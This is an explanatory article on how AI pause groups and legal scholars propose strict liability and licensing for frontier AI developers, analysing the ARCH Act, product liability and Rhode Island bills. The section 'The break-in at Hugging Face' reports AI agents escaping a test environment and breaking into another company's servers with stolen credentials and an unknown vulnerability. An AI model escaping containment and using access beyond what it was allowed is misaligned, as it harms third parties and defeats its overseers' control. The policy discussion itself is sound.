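# Strict Liability and Licensing of Frontier AI Developers as Demands of the Pause Movement

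## What pause groups ask for besides a pause

The pause movement is a loose collection of campaign groups, research institutes and individuals who want governments to halt work on the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, at least until someone can show that people can control them. It became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, circulated an open letter asking for a six-month halt to AI training. Silicon Valley did not heed the call, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) noted when the institute organised a second appeal, for a ban on research towards AI that outperforms the best human minds.

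Many of these groups also ask for two smaller measures, strict liability and licensing. Strict liability would make AI developers pay for catastrophic harm even if they were careful. Licensing would require them to get a government's permission before training or releasing a powerful model. Neither measure orders anyone to stop. Some campaigners support them because they expect them to slow companies down, and others because a halt would need much of the same regulatory system. A few think the measures are a mistake.

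### Paying afterwards and asking beforehand

Under a liability rule, someone who has been harmed can sue, and a court makes the responsible party pay. The rule changes what companies do beforehand only to the extent that they expect to lose such a case and would mind losing it. Under a licensing rule, a company must apply first, and an official who examines its plan can refuse it before anyone has been harmed. Registration is weaker than either, because the company only has to tell the authority what it is doing and can then carry on.

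Liability and licensing fail in different ways. Liability does little if the company has gone bankrupt or the damage exceeds what it can pay, and nothing if no one survives to sue. Licensing depends on officials recognising a dangerous model before it is built, and it does not catch a developer who trains in secret. A country can have both, as many do for nuclear power.

Suppose that a model helps a small group make a pathogen, and 200 people die. Under *negligence*, the ordinary rule for accidents in English and American law, the victims' families win only if they can identify a precaution that a reasonably careful developer would have taken and this one did not. Under *strict liability*, they need to show that the model caused the deaths, and the developer's precautions are no defence. English law already contains both rules. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, published by the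 law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, Out-Law, reports a British legal taskforce's view that a doctor or lawyer who relies on AI without reasonable skill and care could be liable for negligence, while the rules on defective products could impose liability regardless of fault. The taskforce expects the meaning of "reasonable" to shift as AI use develops.

That uncertainty is one reason campaigners prefer the strict rule. Another is the difficulty of getting evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of its model bill for legislators, argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when a few companies make the design, training and safety decisions inside their own laboratories.

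Courts in common-law countries impose strict liability only on certain established grounds. One is that the defendant carried on an *abnormally dangerous activity*, meaning one that stays highly risky even when the people doing it take care. Blasting is the textbook case. The Future of Life Institute's bill (2026) includes findings that place frontier AI in this class. According to these findings, frontier AI carries a high risk of grave harm, reasonable care does not remove that risk, and a small number of companies carry on the activity and profit from it. If a legislature adopted the findings, the statute would settle a question that courts might otherwise decide either way.

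The Future of Life Institute would also apply *joint and several liability* to all the frontier developers that contributed to a harm, so that plaintiffs could collect the full award from any one of them. Suppose company A trained a model, company B altered it, and a court awards the plaintiffs $2 billion and finds B three-quarters responsible. The plaintiffs could collect the whole $2 billion from A, which would then have to recover $1.5 billion from B. If B had no money, A would bear that loss instead of the plaintiffs.

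A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Most draft laws identify these companies by a *compute threshold*, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOPs) in a training run above which a rule applies. Campaigners commonly use 10^25, roughly what Stop AI estimates OpenAI needed to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's bill starts at 10^26, ten times higher, and covers only general-purpose models capable of causing catastrophic harm.

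Counting operations is attractive because a developer knows the rough figure before training starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do. But methods improve, so each year a developer can get the same ability from fewer operations. Stop AI concedes that any cap on operations will eventually become obsolete.

### Who the groups are

PauseAI is the best-known grassroots group, with volunteers organised in national chapters. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, and Maxime Fournes now runs it. A commenter under its fundraising post, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, said the local chapters mostly look after themselves. Its British branch drew hundreds of people to a protest in London in November 2026 to call for both a pause and stricter regulation, as Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes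 njerëzore* reported. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, a separate organisation with its own leadership. The proposal examined below is from the international group.

Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, traces Stop AI to two activists who met through PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI does not allow. Stop AI's members have blocked OpenAI's doors and faced charges for it. The group also wants a permanent ban, while PauseAI wants a halt that could end.

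ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute are policy organisations with professional staff. ControlAI mainly lobbies legislators. Its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, reports more than 400 lawmakers briefed in four countries since November 2024 and over 125 British lawmakers in support. Policy organisations and grassroots groups overlap, because ControlAI also helps tens of thousands of people write to their representatives, and PauseAI also lobbies. However, the policy organisations have produced bills with definitions and penalties, while the grassroots groups have produced lists of demands.

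### PauseAI's proposal

PauseAI lists its demands on a web page that it revises from time to time. In the version of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asked for a treaty, signed by every UN member state, that would set up an international AI safety agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would have to approve new training runs above a certain size, for which PauseAI gives the example of one billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that are adjusted during training). It would also have to approve deployments, after testers had checked for dangerous capabilities.

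Above this first line PauseAI draws a second and much higher one, beyond which the treaty would permit training only if the safety of the system "can be guaranteed". A model crosses the second line if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters;
- its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP;
- its capabilities look likely to exceed those of GPT-4.

The two thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand in parameters, and the lower one is very low. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. If the lower threshold were applied literally, the agency would spend much of its time approving models that hardly anyone considers dangerous. However, PauseAI offers that figure only as an example, and it says the upper threshold does not target narrow systems such as software that reads scans for cancer.

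This amounts to a licensing scheme, with an applicant, an authority and a standard to meet. The standard makes it a pause, because PauseAI holds that nobody can yet guarantee the safety of a system above the upper line. The agency would therefore refuse every such application until somebody could. PauseAI accepts that the refusals might never end, because there may be no way to make such systems safe. It also wants even a controllable system to go ahead only under "strong democratic control", because it believes no single company or country should hold a superintelligence.

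PauseAI mentions liability in one line, outside the treaty. Under the heading "Other measures that effectively slow down", it lists a ban on training with copyrighted material, then a demand to hold model creators liable for criminal acts that people commit with their models. PauseAI argues that this would give creators more incentive to make their models safe. The heading suggests it also favors the rule because it would take up the companies' time and money.

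PauseAI's wording is hard to interpret as a legal rule. It could mean that the developer pays damages or faces prosecution, and it leaves open whether taking care would be a defence. It covers much smaller harms than the Future of Life Institute's bill, which applies only to catastrophes such as the death of 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. PauseAI sets no minimum, so an ordinary fraud committed with a chatbot's help would count. But the wording might not cover what the movement fears most, a disaster that a model causes on its own, because there might be no criminal act to attach the liability to. The institute's bill covers that case by expressly ruling out the defence that a model acted by itself.

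The proposal has changed at least twice since then. In the version of 4 February 2025, PauseAI (2025) called the pause "temporary" and used a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, in place of the comparison with GPT-4. The condition was in substance the same, because OpenAI had reported about 86% for GPT-4. Many models that anyone can download now score higher. The larger change was in how to reach a treaty. PauseAI had given up on the existing AI safety summits, which had produced nothing legally binding, and wanted a faster process that included the United States and China and that no single country could veto. The approving agency, the two numerical thresholds and the line on liability did not change.

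In the newest version, dated 5 April 2026, PauseAI (2026) names the agency the AI Safety Agency and adds a veto for countries. A large enough coalition could block the deployment of a superhuman system even if it is already known to be safe, and could object to the instructions it receives or the values its makers instil in it. A developer would need political consent as well as safety approval, which is much more than regulators of aircraft or medicines usually demand.

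In all three versions, PauseAI wants a global pause because it does not expect countries or companies to stop for long while their rivals continue. The 2024 and 2025 versions still urge individual countries to act immediately, above all the United States, or California on its own, because almost all the leading companies are there.

### Where the other platforms put liability and licensing

ControlAI has given licensing the most detailed treatment. Its brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* builds on commitments from the 2024 Seoul AI summit and proposes that governments turn their AI safety institutes into regulators. These regulators would license the training of large models, the data centres behind them and the applications built on top. They would also enforce prohibitions that apply even to licensed developers, including one on AI that surpasses human intelligence in general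 tasks. They could revoke licences, delete systems and pursue criminal charges against offenders.

In 2026 ControlAI made the prohibition its leading demand. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* would ban the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI) in Britain and restrict its precursors "as a first step toward an international agreement". The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September, a day after ControlAI published it (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026). ControlAI still supports smaller measures when lawmakers offer them. It backs an American bill that would let regulators throttle or shut down a dangerous model (Representative Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*).

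The Future of Life Institute asks for a prohibition and for strict liability in separate documents. Its October 2025 statement sought a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The liability bill followed in July 2026, and its summary bases the case on incentives and does not mention a halt. *Keep the Future Human*, a plan by the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, combines the two, proposing strict liability alongside legal caps on computing power and safety standards that rise with a system's capability.

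Other advocates proposed oversight because they doubted that a pause could pass. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, notes that many people do not find PauseAI's global pause politically palatable. It proposes instead a treaty under which oversight begins above a compute threshold and the overseers may order a pause if they find the risk unacceptable. Development would therefore continue until there was evidence for stopping it, whereas PauseAI would stop it until there was evidence for resuming. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes the treaty in more detail and reviews rival proposals.

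| Platform | Liability | Licensing or approval |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A side measure to slow development | Part of the pause: the agency that approves training also withholds approval |
| ControlAI | Absent from its licensing brief | Part of the ban: one regulator would do both |
| Future of Life Institute | A separate bill; part of the package in Aguirre's plan | Part of that package, as tiered safety standards |
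| *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* | Not the focus | A fallback where a global pause cannot pass |
| Stop AI | No demand | A distraction, by implication |

### The dispute over asking for less

The last row includes "by implication" because Stop AI does not discuss AI licences, though its reasoning is incompatible with them. Stop AI holds that no experiment could show that a smarter-than-human system will stay safe forever, and that people should therefore never build one. Licensing assumes that some applicant can qualify. If nobody ever could, a licensing office could only refuse every application or make a fatal mistake, and by operating, it would legitimise the work campaigners want stopped, presenting it as something a responsible company may do.

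Stop AI comes closest to stating a suspicion of official approval in its demand for a federal agency. It says the agency's members must not profit from AI and must understand it without a company's help. Most importantly, they must believe that controlling a superintelligence is impossible, because Stop AI thinks they would otherwise fail to impose the ban. The suspicion has some basis. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI advocated the licensing of powerful models in 2023, and a campaigner may reasonably wonder why a company would ask for a rule that would stop it.

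Stop AI's positive demands are less carefully worked out. It wants to destroy every model above 10^25 FLOP first and then lower the cap to 10^12. It appears to confuse a total with a speed in the second figure, since it compares that figure with the number of operations IBM's Watson computer could do *per second*. An ordinary graphics card does more than 10^12 operations in a second, so the cap would cover nearly every neural network in use. Stop AI foresees that infrastructure might collapse and prefers that to extinction.

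Another objection to both liability and licensing is that they could reduce momentum toward a ban. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, the philosophers Peder Skjelbred and Aksel Sterri start from an argument by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that preventing AI accidents may make a ban less likely, because accidents would frighten the public into supporting one. They compare this with socialists' question of whether social democratic reforms pacify the working class, and with the question, for people who want to abolish animal farming, of whether better welfare rules put "a friendly face" on it. On this argument, a liability law that made accidents rarer would weaken the case for a ban.

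Skjelbred and Sterri see most of the difficulties with acting on this argument. Letting people come to harm to win support for a ban is ethically doubtful. An accident that would build support may never happen, since a dangerous system might behave well until it was too powerful to stop. And campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would have little credibility when drawing lessons from it. This last difficulty is the most practical, because a movement that had opposed liability for AI companies would struggle to justify its position to the victims.

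The reply to Stop AI is that a pause needs an institution that can refuse permission, and that such an institution closely resembles a licensing authority. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that wants a halt, provides good evidence for this because it has little enthusiasm for half measures. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* separates "stepping stones", which are easier to pass and less useful, from proposals that address the core problem, and MIRI's staff have far more to offer on the latter. Yet the halt they drafted includes an approval process. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) forbids training above an upper threshold. For a run above a lower threshold, it requires a report, supervised access to the data and the consent of American and Chinese inspectors on site. A technical body then monitors the run and can pause it.

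*A Narrow Path*, a plan whose lead author, Andrea Miotti, heads ControlAI, presents the same idea as a sequence. Countries first create national institutions and laws that prevent uncontrollable AI, and international institutions then keep rivalry between countries from undermining those controls. One reader who commented on the plan thought better algorithms would let developers evade a regulator who watches only large data centres. Another thought the plan's ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems would be either too unpopular to enact or too weak to matter.

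Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a pause with federal review of models, which would let development resume through approval. MeriTalk reports that the bill would pause advanced development until a new federal agency had safety rules and a process for reviewing models, while superintelligence would stay banned. According to his office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, the agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life. Irreplaceable, a newer group that organised walkouts in 50 American cities and campuses in October 2026, makes a similar demand. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) describes it as a freeze that would give the public and Congress time to set rules.

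Stop AI's favourite precedent supports the other side's case for licensing. Stop AI credits the British group Just Stop Oil with pressing the government to issue no new oil and gas licences. Whether the protests caused that decision is debatable, but the government could make it only because companies already needed a licence to drill.

The reply establishes that a pause requires a body with the power to approve or refuse, but not that a body set up to grant licences would ever refuse them. PauseAI's agency would refuse approval by default until there was proof of safety. A national licensing office created on its own would probably expect competent applicants to succeed, and its staff and procedures would develop around that expectation. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the standard written into the law and who carries the burden of proof.

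This reply supports liability less, because a liability statute creates no inspectors and no power to stop a training run. The case for including liability in a pause platform depends on the prediction that the prospect of paying for a catastrophe would make companies slower or more careful. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute both assert this, but neither gives an estimate in its platform of how large the effect would be.

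## How strict liability for catastrophic harm would work

Of the groups described above, the Future of Life Institute has done the most to turn the demand for liability into legal text. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a seven-page template that a state legislator can introduce after filling in the state's name. It works entirely through lawsuits and the threat of them, and it creates no agency and sets no safety standard. The rest of this section follows a lawsuit under the act from the choice of defendant to the payment of damages.

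### The defendant and the harm

Only frontier developers can be defendants. A company qualifies if it has carried out or directed a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP and develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. Parent companies and subsidiaries also qualify if they share day-to-day authority over the work on models. Passive investors and lenders do not. A frontier model is one that can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and is capable of causing a catastrophe. After a catastrophe, plaintiffs could cite the event as proof of that capability.

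The 10^26 FLOP threshold applies to the company, not the model. The Future of Life Institute's summary for legislators gives a different impression by describing the covered models as ones trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The difference will matter more as methods improve. If a company once trained a model above the threshold and later releases a much smaller one that is just as dangerous, the bill covers the smaller model. The bill would not cover a rival that reached the same capability without ever doing a training run that large, even if its model killed many people.

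The plaintiffs must then show that the harm was catastrophic, which means at least one of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months.

Plaintiffs can add up deaths from separate events over twelve months, across all the models that one developer controls. The institute's examples are a bioweapon and crippled infrastructure, but the rule might also cover a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users if courts found that it had caused 100 separate suicides in a year. The bill would not help the families of 99 people who died in one disaster unless they could add another death from the same twelve months. Otherwise, they would have to prove negligence or a defect.

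The other two limits are less clear. Damage to property may not include lost business or the cost of rebuilding computer systems, which can be the main losses from a cyberattack. The infrastructure clause has no minimum figure and covers "any model or asset" whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the state. "Model" is probably a mistake for "system", the word in the federal definition that the bill cites.

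### A released model and 120 deaths

Suppose company A trains a general-purpose model and publishes its weights, so anyone can download and change it. Company B, also a frontier developer, fine-tunes the model by training it further on biology data. A small group uses B's version to make a pathogen, and 120 people die.

The families can sue both companies without showing that either was careless, but nothing in the bill makes causation easier to prove. They would need evidence that the group relied on the model and would have failed, or killed fewer people, without it. The companies would reply that the group could have learned the same things from textbooks, and that the killers' own decision was the legal cause of the deaths. The ARCH Act rules out the defence that a model acted by itself, but it has no matching clause for deliberate misuse by a person. The institute clearly means to cover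 misuse, because its summary mentions help with a bioweapon, but a careful legislator would state this in the bill.

If the families prove causation, joint and several liability lets them collect the full damages from A, which can then sue B for a contribution. The court divides the loss according to how much each company's work contributed to the model's capabilities and to the form in which the killers used it, and how close each company's actions were to the harm. It does not consider how careful each company was. B could owe the larger share because its training in biology contributed more, even if B had tested its version for months and A had published the weights against the advice of its own safety staff.

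If B were instead a start-up that had never made a 10^26 run, it would owe nothing under the bill, and A could not use the bill to claim a contribution from it. The families could still sue B for negligence.

Because A published its weights, a further rule makes it strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of a model derived from it, in the five years after release. It is unclear whether this rule extends or limits A's liability. The general rule already covers developers that release weights, with no time limit and no requirement that the harm be foreseeable, so the five-year rule adds almost nothing unless it replaces the general rule for open-weight models. In that case, A is better off than a company that kept its weights private. The Future of Life Institute's summary describes the liability as lasting five years, which suggests that the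 institute intended a limit.

The bill exempts the cloud company that hosted B's version, the software firm that built a laboratory assistant on it and the reseller that sold access, as long as they are independent of the frontier developers. It also exempts universities. The bill preserves ordinary claims, so the families could still sue the software firm for negligence. They have six years from when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it. They may not need to live in the state, because the bill applies wherever the harm occurred if people could use the model there. Defendants would surely dispute a single state's power to legislate so broadly.

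The institute wants these exemptions because AI companies use contracts to pass liability to their customers. If B's contract requires the software firm to reimburse B for any damages, the bill voids that requirement, along with terms that cap damages or force victims into arbitration. But the clause is so broad that it voids any contract under which someone other than a frontier developer must indemnify a frontier developer, which includes liability insurance policies. Taken literally, it would stop developers from insuring against the liability that the bill creates. The institute almost certainly did not intend this, and an exception for insurers would fix it.

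### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the agents got into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

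Much of a claim against OpenAI under the ARCH Act would be straightforward. The institute gives OpenAI as one example of a frontier developer. The bill covers development and training as well as release, so OpenAI could not argue that the models were experimental. It also could not use the agents' autonomy as a defence.

The claim would almost certainly fail on the amount of harm. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and no reported damage comes close to $1 billion. The best remaining argument would be that the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. A coalition of state attorneys general alleges that the model entered several computer networks before the breach at Hugging Face, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. If one of those networks had belonged to an electricity company and the agents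 had shut it down, the argument would be strong. But the federal definition covers only systems so vital that their loss would debilitate national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but losing it for a few days would not harm the country that severely.

Because the bill covers only catastrophes, Hugging Face would have received nothing under it, even though the break-in is very close to what the pause movement warns about.

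On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition law and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community. Bonta wants a judge to impose civil penalties, order OpenAI to change its practices and make it give up the profits it made from them.

Most of the suit's substance is about fault, although negligence is not among its headings. California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, left out or removed safeguards while testing them, and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". A plaintiff under the ARCH Act would not have to prove any of this. OpenAI's response also fits a dispute about fault. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every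 major AI lab has identified, and listed the safeguards that the company has added since. What other companies do is evidence of what reasonable care requires under a fault-based rule, but it would be irrelevant under strict liability.

### Injunctions before any harm, and other drafting problems

The ARCH Act also lets a state attorney general sue for an injunction, civil penalties or other relief. Penalties are capped at $5 million per violation, unless the catastrophe is a disruption of critical infrastructure, in which case there is no cap. The clause does not require harm to have occurred before a court can grant an injunction. Another section declares the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. An attorney general might combine the two and ask a court to stop a training run before anyone is hurt.

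A court would probably refuse to order a developer to stop training a model under the ARCH Act. An injunction normally restrains a legal wrong, and the bill does not forbid anything. Just as strict liability for blasting does not make blasting unlawful, a developer could not violate the Act until its model had caused a catastrophe. But judges can sometimes restrain threatened harm, so an attorney general with strong evidence that a particular model was about to cause a disaster would have an arguable case. Public nuisance law, which California has used against OpenAI, seems a more conventional basis for such an order. A legislature that wants courts to be able to stop training would do better to grant that power explicitly and give judges a standard to apply.

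Another problem is that the bill's declaration that frontier development is abnormally dangerous could extend strict liability beyond catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute's summary describes the activity as ultra-hazardous "only when" a model causes catastrophic harm. The bill itself declares the activity abnormally dangerous within the meaning of the state's common law, without that condition, and preserves every other legal claim. At common law, strict liability for such activities applies even if there is only one victim. The family of a single person killed by a frontier model might therefore rely on the declaration and avoid the threshold of 100 deaths. If courts accepted this, the bill would create a general rule of strict liability for frontier AI.

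The ARCH Act also has smaller drafting faults. It gives the right to sue to "any person suffering catastrophic harm", although a threshold of 100 deaths describes harm to a group, not to one person. The open-weight rule and several exemptions refer to a "high-capability AI model", which the bill never defines. The bill also leaves unclear whether it covers models released before it takes effect. Judges could resolve these problems sensibly, but defendants with a billion dollars at stake would force them to do so case by case.

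### Two other designs

The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, stays closer to existing law. It classifies a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, and plaintiffs are already testing the question. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a suit that accuses OpenAI of violating product liability laws and also includes a negligence claim.

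The product liability bill has no minimum number of victims, but the plaintiff must prove that the model was defective. To decide this, a court considers whether people could realistically have understood and stopped the model, whether the developer had reasonable safety and security measures, and whether its testing was rigorous and independent enough. This test is much closer to negligence than the ARCH Act's. It is still demanding, because a developer cannot rely on an off switch that nobody could have used in time, and following industry practice is not a complete defence.

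This bill would assign liability for the 120 deaths differently. The software firm that the ARCH Act exempts could have to pay the full award, because distributors and deployers are jointly liable with developers if their own acts helped cause the harm. Company A would gain a defence, escaping liability if it could prove that B had substantially altered the model in a way A could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the deaths. Routine fine-tuning does not count as a substantial alteration, nor does any change that A should have known its release would make possible. A developer that publishes its weights would therefore find the defence hard to use.

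The most useful part of the product liability bill may be its rule on evidence. Developers must keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years after release, and if they fail to produce them, the court may count this against them when deciding whether the model was defective. The ARCH Act has no such duty, which is strange because the institute's main complaint about negligence is that victims cannot find out what happens inside the laboratories, and victims would need the same records to prove causation.

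The Rhode Island General Assembly has considered a bill, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), under which courts would judge the model's conduct instead of the developer's. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some fine-tuned versions of them. The developer would be strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using the model, if the model did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime had a sane adult done it. For torts and crimes that depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind, the court would presume that the model had the same state of mind as a person who acted that way, unless the developer rebuts the presumption.

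The developer has a defence if it proves that the model met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. If a model made a diagnosis as carefully as a competent doctor would have, its developer would not be liable if the diagnosis was wrong. The bill also protects the developer when a model performs worse than its user expected but does nothing that would be wrongful if a person did it. The human standard makes sense for work that people already do, but it gives courts little guidance on work that no person could do, such as searching millions of lines of code for vulnerabilities overnight. It also doesn't account for scale, since a model that is as careful as a person may repeat the same mistake in thousands of places at once.

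The Rhode Island rule applies only to conduct that the user neither intended nor could reasonably have anticipated, so it does not cover deliberate misuse. The families of the 120 people killed by the pathogen would get nothing under it. Hugging Face would have a better chance, assuming that its losses count as an injury, because it was not using the model and a person who broke into its servers would have committed a crime. However, the user was OpenAI itself. If OpenAI could reasonably have anticipated the attack, as California alleges, the rule would not apply, and Hugging Face would have to sue for negligence.

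Representative Carson and two colleagues introduced the bill in January 2025, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee. A similar bill followed in February 2026, which suggests that the first had not passed. BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026) records that a committee recommended holding the new bill for further study on 26 March 2026. Many Rhode Island bills go no further after that step. The new version keeps both defences. BillTrack50's summary mentions no compute threshold and describes a developer as anyone who trains or fine-tunes an AI system, so the new bill may cover much smaller companies than the first.

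### Whether negligence would do as well

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that negligence cannot address the central problem, the decision to build such systems at all. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. The court will consider whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. In an AI case, Weil expects courts to examine the developer's testing and safeguards, but not whether it was reasonable to train and release a poorly understood system. A developer that took all the standard precautions would probably win, even if its engineers knew the precautions were unlikely to work.

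This argument suits the pause movement because the movement objects to the activity itself, not only to carelessness. Under strict liability, the developer has to weigh the activity against its risks. If it expects a model to earn $3 billion and cause $5 billion in damages that it would have to pay, it loses money by releasing the model, however good its safety record. This incentive is weaker when a disaster would cost more than the company's assets. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, adds that strict liability is easier for courts to apply, since they do not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. It also gives developers a reason to look for new safety methods, whereas under negligence they need only adopt established ones.

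Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, thinks Weil underestimates negligence. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that a jury can find it careless to release a model at all if a serious risk remains. Courts have reasoned this way before. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a Pennsylvania court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case about a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket where they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. Drivers do not face this question because society accepts ordinary driving, but Ramakrishnan sees no similar acceptance of AI systems with unpredictable and dangerous behaviour. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI company defended itself by claiming that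 a model's misbehaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The companies instead claim that they took reasonable precautions.

Ramakrishnan is probably right that Weil states the rule too absolutely. But both precedents concern a particular danger, one drug or one cricket ground, so they are weaker evidence that a jury would condemn the training of frontier models in general. Ramakrishnan also accepts that judges sometimes dismiss such claims before a jury hears them. A developer planning its next training run may reasonably think that such a verdict is too unlikely to affect its decision.

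#### The comparison with blasting

The analogy with blasting has several weaknesses. Dynamite is obviously dangerous, whereas no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe, and experts disagree about how likely one is. A blaster sets off the explosion, while an AI developer often supplies a tool that someone else misuses. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to apply this form of strict liability to sellers of dangerous things, including guns. Courts are also reluctant to call an activity abnormally dangerous once it is common, and building powerful models may soon be common.

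A statute would remove the doctrinal part of this objection, as Ramakrishnan accepts, because legislatures can declare an activity abnormally dangerous even if courts have held otherwise. The absence of a catastrophe so far is not a strong reason to wait either, since the rule is meant to influence decisions before one happens. Weil points out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Having signed it would make it somewhat harder for their companies to argue in court that the comparison with dynamite is exaggerated.

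A better objection is that blasting does not have the wide benefits that AI does. Ramakrishnan worries that if a developer has to pay whenever someone misuses an answer about safe doses of a medicine, but earns little when the answer helps, it will make its model refuse too many useful requests. Weil would reward benefits separately, with subsidies such as grants and tax credits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy does not change the incentive to refuse a particular request, and that officials could not realistically run one precise enough to do so.

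The ARCH Act's thresholds exclude most of Ramakrishnan's examples, because a mistaken answer about a medicine rarely contributes to 100 deaths. They do not exclude a model that finds software vulnerabilities, which helps defenders as well as attackers. Its developer would be liable for a successful attack on the electricity grid but would receive nothing for the attacks the model helped prevent. The bill does not address this imbalance, so its supporters have to argue either that the attacks would do more harm than the defence does good, or that developers can help defenders without giving attackers the same help.

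#### Proving causation

Strict liability makes causation easier to prove in one respect. Under negligence, the families of the 120 victims must show that the developer's carelessness caused the deaths. If company A skipped a safety test, for example, they must show that the test would have led A to withhold the model or make it safer, and that the victims would then have lived. Weil considers this very difficult when nobody understands the model's inner workings. Under strict liability, the families need to prove only that the model caused the deaths.

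Ramakrishnan thinks this gain is smaller than it looks, because courts already relax the rules of proof when a defendant has clearly been careless. If a company failed to warn of a danger, for example, courts may presume that the victim would have heeded the warning. A judge who has heard no evidence of carelessness has less reason to relax these rules, so strict liability might lead judges to demand stronger proof of causation, although Ramakrishnan calls this speculative.

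The difficulty is greatest with open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of how people use it, but it cannot see what they do with a model on their own computers. A developer that fears lawsuits therefore has a perverse incentive to publish its weights, because victims would struggle to identify the model an attacker used. Under negligence, a jury might consider this riskier form of release careless, which discourages developers from choosing it. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability lacks this deterrent. The ARCH Act's five-year rule does not provide it, since victims cannot use the rule without identifying the model.

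#### Discouraging research into risks

Ramakrishnan's most serious objection is that liability discourages developers from finding out how dangerous their models are. A company that investigates a risk produces documents that plaintiffs can later use to prove that the model could cause the harm and that the company knew. Makers of toxic substances have faced the same incentive to avoid investigating. The problem is worse in AI because society relies on developers to discover most of the risks, and no regulator requires them to. Negligence law has this problem too, but a company sued for negligence can at least present its research as evidence of care, which would not help it under strict liability.

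Fault-based suits can also reveal facts. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. A plaintiff who does not need to prove fault has less reason to look for such evidence, although the hope of punitive damages would still be a reason to do so.

The best reply follows from Weil's argument about incentives. A developer that must pay for any catastrophe wants to know what might cause one, because it cannot prevent a problem it has not found. This is convincing when the problem is cheap to fix, but less so when the only solution is to abandon a profitable model and the company's own research might be the only proof that the model caused the disaster. The product liability bill handles this better than the ARCH Act, because a court deciding whether a model was defective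 would count inadequate testing against the developer.

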